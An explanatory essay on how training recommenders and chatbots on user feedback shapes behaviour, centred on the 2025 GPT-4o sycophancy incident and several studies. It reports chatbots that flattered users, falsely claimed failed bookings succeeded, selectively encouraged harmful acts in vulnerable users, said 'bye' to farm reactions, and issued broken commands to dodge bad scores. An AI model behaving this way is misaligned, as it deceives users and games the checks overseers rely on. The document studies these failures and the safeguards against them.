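Random exposure is the most direct remedy for an exposure loop because it produces evidence about items the system would have ignored. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes how Netflix randomly assigned users to eight groups of about a million each. For five weeks, each group saw more titles from one category, such as a particular language, in place of randomly selected titles from outside it. The changes in exposure were about as large as those in Netflix's routine tests, so a large platform can do this without seriously harming its product.

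Random exposure shows people some items they probably won't like. It also does less to prevent changes in taste. If the recommender in the cooking and travel example chose a topic at random in one round out of five, the leading topic would still gain about 0.16 in ten rounds, instead of 0.20. The bedtime reminders also show that exploration can uncover an interest that the system then uses to keep people up at night.

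Long-running holdout groups can reveal changes in taste, but only if the company has both groups rate the same items. Suppose a control group gets topics at random while everyone else gets the cooking feed. After ten rounds, the control group would rate its own feed at about 0.50 and the others would rate theirs at 0.71, an apparent gain of about 0.21. If both groups rated the same cooking videos, the control group would give them 0.51 on average, which would show that nearly all of the gain came from a change in taste.

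But a random feed would be unpleasant for months, and the people most annoyed by it might leave, which would bias the comparison. Keeping the control group on the old ranking is kinder to users but less informative, because that ranking has also shaped users' tastes.

Slower updating gives a company more time to notice a problem. In Krueger and colleagues' game, learners also exploited the hidden incentive less often when selection was less frequent. But if the system in the cooking example reconsidered its choice only every five rounds, interests would still end at 0.71 and 0.29, because the person would see just as many cooking videos. Slower updating also prolongs mistakes in an exposure loop and makes the system take longer to adapt when people's interests change for reasons unrelated to the recommendations.

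Shortening the system's planning horizon has a similar drawback. It can prevent influence that takes many steps to increase the system's reward, but a system that plans only one step ahead can't learn that clickbait will eventually make people trust it less.

Penalising induced change is the only one of these remedies to act directly on the taste loop. It reduces engagement and also prevents some changes users would have welcomed, because the penalty applies to any departure from the baseline. A company could make exceptions for changes that users say in advance they want, such as learning to enjoy classical music. That would give users some say over how the feed may change them, at least for changes they can foresee.

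## ChatGPT's 2025 flattery incident and training chatbots on user ratings

Unlike a recommender, which chooses among posts and videos that other people have made, a chatbot writes its own answers, and its developers can train it on users' ratings of them. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered people and endorsed their bad ideas. OpenAI withdrew it within days and said that a new training signal, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably made the problem worse.

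### How ratings train a chatbot

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) outlines the training process. Engineers take a model already trained on a large amount of text and train it further on examples of good answers. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model answers a prompt, several reward signals score the answer, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. Each signal has a weight, so the total works much like a feed's value function.

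Users can't rate every answer a chatbot produces during training, so developers often train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how users would rate them. Similarly, a feed's survey model predicts how users would answer survey questions.

### The April 2025 update

OpenAI began releasing the ChatGPT update on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it "has potential", according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries,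 2025).

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had realized that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Offline tests, which score a model's answers to prepared prompts, generally looked good. In a live comparison, the small number of users who got the new version seemed to like it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, report that users preferred the new version's answers and were more likely to come back daily.

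Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. According to the Times, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought the model was too eager to prolong conversations and to validate people in extravagant language. OpenAI's published guidelines discouraged sycophancy and staff had discussed the risk, but the company had no launch test for it. OpenAI chose to trust users' apparent approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

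As Meta did with its survey of Reels viewers, OpenAI used the same signal in both training and testing, since it judges live comparisons partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Return visits, a separate measure, gave the same result. Public complaints exposed the fault, and some came from people who had deliberately presented bad ideas to the chatbot. Someone who sincerely believes in a business plan has less reason to complain when the chatbot praises it.

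### What OpenAI established about the cause

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". Its second, published on 2 May, described the changes in more detail and was more cautious about the cause of the problem.

OpenAI said the update had added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and the use of fresher data. Its "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial alone but might have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the others. OpenAI believed the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so broadly.

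Two changes to a chatbot's training reward can be harmless separately but do damage together. Suppose the main reward is 0.60 for an honest reply and 0.50 for a flattering one, while the predicted user ratings are 0.40 for the honest reply and 0.90 for the flattering one. One change gives user ratings 12 percent of the total weight. Another, intended to improve something else, raises the flattering reply's main reward to 0.55. The honest reply still scores higher after either change alone, but with both changes the flattering reply scores 0.592 and the honest one 0.576.

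| | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| Original reward | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Ratings added | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Other change only | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| Both changes | 0.58 | 0.59 |

The honest reply wins until engineers make both changes. Testing each one separately would not have revealed the problem.

Training the same model again without the user ratings would show how much of the sycophancy came from them, but OpenAI doesn't report that experiment in either of its accounts. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report a firmer conclusion from inside the company, that staff had given too much weight to exchanges users liked. That fits OpenAI's published explanation, but it doesn't show how large the ratings' effect was.

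Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included the March version that the company had restored. OpenAI didn't want to go back further because it would have lost improvements in mathematics, science and coding. Engineers can change a feed's ranking at once by setting one weight to zero, but removing a reward signal from the formula doesn't change a chatbot until its developers train it again, because the signal has already altered the model.

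### What OpenAI changed

After withdrawing the update, OpenAI said that behaviour problems, including deception, unreliability and personality, could now block a launch, even if the evidence was qualitative and live comparisons looked good. It promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to expert testers and sometimes let volunteers try a model early. It also said it would revise how it used feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

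OpenAI's August statement *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says the company had changed how it used feedback but does not describe the change. It also says OpenAI tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. The withdrawn update had done well on daily return rates.

OpenAI made sycophancy part of the objective for its next main model by scoring answers for it and using the score as a reward signal in training, according to the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025). On prepared conversations, the sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early live tests, sycophantic answers were 69 percent less common among free users and 75 percent less common among paying ones. The live figures are more convincing because they cover what people actually asked, but both measurements depend on OpenAI's own definition of sycophancy.

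Some users found GPT-5 cold. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with people, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5 percent more daily users by the end of the year. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, some users protested, although only 0.1 percent still used it every day, according to Fortune (2026). These protests are also user feedback, but the company can't tell from them whether GPT-4o had served these people well or had accustomed them to approval, as a feed can shape its viewers' tastes.

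### Simulated users who reward harmful answers

GPT-4o's flattery was obvious enough for users to mock. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, had already tested whether training on user feedback could produce behaviour that is both worse and harder to notice. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had been through safety training, and simulated users in four settings:

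- people describing a personal problem, such as gambling or drug use, to a therapy chatbot
- people asking for help with a booking when the booking tool had failed, which they couldn't see
- people wondering whether to try something harmful, such as smoking
- people asking political questions that revealed their own views

Another language model played the users and rated each answer from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. They then trained the chatbot on those conversations, collected new ones and repeated the cycle until the ratings stopped rising.

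Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in every setting. The therapy chatbot encouraged addiction, violence and theft when users wanted approval for them. The booking assistant said failed bookings had succeeded, or tried to talk people out of the trip. In the third setting, the chatbot left out risks, which made users more likely to go ahead. In the fourth, it agreed strongly with extreme opinions. Larger models from another family, Google's Gemma 2, also became more harmful.

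At first every simulated user rewarded such answers, which is unrealistic for therapy. The researchers therefore had most users rate answers sensibly and left a minority "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to identify them and encouraged their harmful behaviour while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

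Suppose encouragement raises the rating by 4 points with a gameable user and lowers it by 4 with anyone else. Encouraging everybody would cut the average rating by 3.84 points, while encouraging only the gameable 2 percent would raise it by 0.08. That gain is tiny, but no other ratings fall, so even this small a share is enough for training that maximises the average to favour encouraging only those users.

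The chatbot could pick out these users because their profiles described them as gullible or dependent on it. It could also learn to use an arbitrary cue. In a version where half the users were gameable and the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target people who liked red. When users' opening messages were identical and the chatbot had to identify gameable users through conversation, it often misjudged people. In that version, it behaved harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with gameable users and 20 percent of those with others.

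Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. The first was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. This did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, even when they made up 75 percent of the data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The tests were weak in any case, since the harmful model scored no worse than the original when 2 percent of users were gameable.

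The second remedy was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, review the conversations and remove harmful ones before training. The researchers tried four versions, including one with a five-point harm scale and one that used the rejected conversations as bad examples. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned instead to steer people away from booking, which the reviewer often did not flag as a problem. In the therapy and political settings, the reviewer removed most of the plainly harmful conversations, but the chatbot still became harmful by learning from the borderline ones that remained.

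These results depend on simulated users that Williams and colleagues designed to reward bad answers. They made the booking tool fail every time and had users who took a harmful step enjoy it, which they concede is unrealistic. The experiments therefore don't show how often real users reward such behaviour, only that training is likely to produce a model that identifies and exploits those who do. Even a very small share of users can be many people. In 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.07 percent of ChatGPT users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, though they would not necessarily rate harmful answers highly.

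### Training for "love" reactions

In an experiment at Meta, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a chatbot to earn the heart, or "love", reaction that users can add to a Meta AI reply. Only about 0.1 percent of replies receive one. The researchers chose it because it was plainly positive and because new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active a week later, though that is only a correlation.

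They trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get a heart, using a million replies, a tenth of which had one. They then trained three versions of a larger model that differed only in the weight on this prediction. All three also had rewards for helpfulness (weight 0.7) and safety (weight 0.3). In a live test, each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on "love" | Love reactions | Helpfulness score | Safety violations | Replies containing "bye" |
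|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The last column shows reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. People often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so replies containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one, and the model learned to say goodbye. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The version with the heavier weight sometimes ended conversations for no reason, and when one user typed gibberish, it said goodbye repeatedly.

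This is the causal form of Goodhart's law, because a farewell accompanies satisfaction but doesn't cause it. Ratings also don't always push chatbots the same way, since OpenAI's update made ChatGPT too likely to prolong conversations, while Meta's model was too quick to end them.

The gain in hearts was small in absolute terms, rising only from about 100 to 128 per 100,000 replies even at the heavier weight. Ordinary answers also became less helpful. If the helpfulness scores work as they do in a standard preference model, a drop of 0.25 means that trained raters would prefer the baseline's answer about 56 percent of the time. At the lighter weight, they would prefer it about 52 percent of the time. Han and colleagues thought the lighter version struck a healthy balance, but its gain in hearts is less certain. The 95 percent interval runs from about 1 to 19 percent, and the calculation treats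 each prompt as independent, although one person may have sent several.

The reward model had seemed reliable because its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in real reactions across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts. But it had mostly learned tone. It was poor at telling true answers from false ones, and it gave lower scores to justified refusals because people seldom reward a refusal with a heart. Models trained to earn hearts became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, and hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship.

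### Why a chatbot is harder to correct than a feed

Training a chatbot on user ratings automatically increases whatever behavior the ratings reward, whereas on Facebook, publishers and political parties had to work out what the ranking rewarded and then produce more of it.

Suppose 10 percent of a model's draft replies are flattering, and raters always prefer those. If developers pick the best of four drafts each time, 34 percent of their picks will be flattering. If the model learns to write like the picks and the developers repeat the procedure, the share rises to 81 percent. Picking from more drafts in a single round has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical study from 2026, treats the number of drafts as a measure of optimisation pressure, because picking from more drafts yields replies with more extreme rewards. The study defines sycophancy more narrowly than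 OpenAI does, as endorsing a user's false belief.

That definition points to another difficulty, which is that people often can't tell whether a chatbot's reply is right, because they asked about something they didn't know. Someone who has watched a video at least knows whether they enjoyed it. The simulated traveller who is told that a flight is booked gives a good rating, then learns at the airport that it wasn't. More ratings wouldn't help, because everyone in that position would make the same mistake.

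A user who rates a chatbot's answer has usually written the question too, and may have put a hope or an opinion into it. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, suggests that this combination is a probable source of sycophancy. A paid rater judging a stranger's business plan has no stake in hearing that it is brilliant. Paid raters can also be fooled, but Williams and colleagues point out that a model usually has no information about the rater who will judge it, so it can't adapt its answer to that person's weaknesses. It may have a lot of information about a user, particularly if it has access to earlier conversations.

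### The case for using ratings

Han and colleagues argue that paid raters follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from the public's. A company that ignored its users' ratings would be training its chatbot to satisfy its own staff and contractors. User ratings are also plentiful and cost little to collect, and users don't need to compare two answers to the same question. In a test on public data, a reward model trained on separate good and bad examples was only 3 percent less accurate than one trained on matched pairs.

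Negative ratings may be safer to use than positive ones. OpenAI says a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, whereas a thumbs-up can mean that the answer was correct, kind or merely agreeable. But negative ratings can also mislead, since users in the booking experiment marked down the honest admission that the tool had failed.

The argument is strongest where users find out whether an answer worked. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the software company Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, on programmers' responses to it. Cursor collects these responses, updates the model, tests it and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In a live comparison, the model's edits were 2.28 percent more likely to stay in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

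Composer still learned to exploit the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a bad score. Cursor began counting those examples as failures. Later the model learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. Engineers noticed that it was editing less and changed the reward.

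Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are easier to catch with real users than in a simulation, because people who are trying to get work done won't tolerate them. That is plausible when a programmer's edit never arrives, but less plausible for a hidden security flaw, which can stay in the code and count as a success for years.

### Live feedback with safeguards

Other developers use user signals less directly in training. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a chatbot in public use whose developers built models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. The predictions agreed well with the developers' main measure of quality, but a training experiment failed, and the developers concluded that the models should not be used as a direct reward.

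The developers identified several biases in the thumbs-up ratings. Users give a thumbs-up to the final answer but not to a clarifying question, so the model favours long answers over useful questions. They also tend to give it at the end of a conversation, when flattery is common. The proportion of good ratings differs between uses, such as romantic role-play, so a reward model can predict ratings well by recognising the type of conversation without judging the answer. It may also respond to the user's mood earlier in the conversation. The developers now use the reward model's predictions only as extra scores when they rank candidate answers. This reduces how strongly the model is optimised for the ratings but doesn't remove the biases.

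*SAGE* (2026) describes a system that revises a mental-health chatbot's written instructions to improve retention. Clinicians review every proposed revision before the system tests it on users. The system then promotes the version with the best retention among those that pass limits on safety violations and sycophancy. One version, designed to be brief, had acceptable retention but about five times as much sycophancy as the version it was tested against, so the developers excluded it. Over eight rounds, sycophancy in the promoted versions stayed between about 1.6 and 2.7 percent.

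OpenAI's 2025 launch had no such limit. A separate limit works better than a small weight because a large gain in retention can't make up for exceeding the limit. The limits on safety violations and sycophancy may still allow a version that raises retention by making people dependent on the chatbot.

Developers can also use feedback to find faults and let engineers decide how to fix them. In a 2026 talk reported by Arize, which sells tools for monitoring AI systems, Stuart Sy of OpenAI discussed corrections that people make in conversation, such as telling the chatbot that an answer is wrong and why. OpenAI uses a language model to extract these corrections from the chats of users who have agreed to let it train on their data. Sy said that this yielded two to three times as much usable feedback. A correction contains more information than a thumbs-down, and it can come from people who never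 press the buttons. But users can only correct mistakes they notice, so the traveller with no booking would have nothing to report until it was too late.
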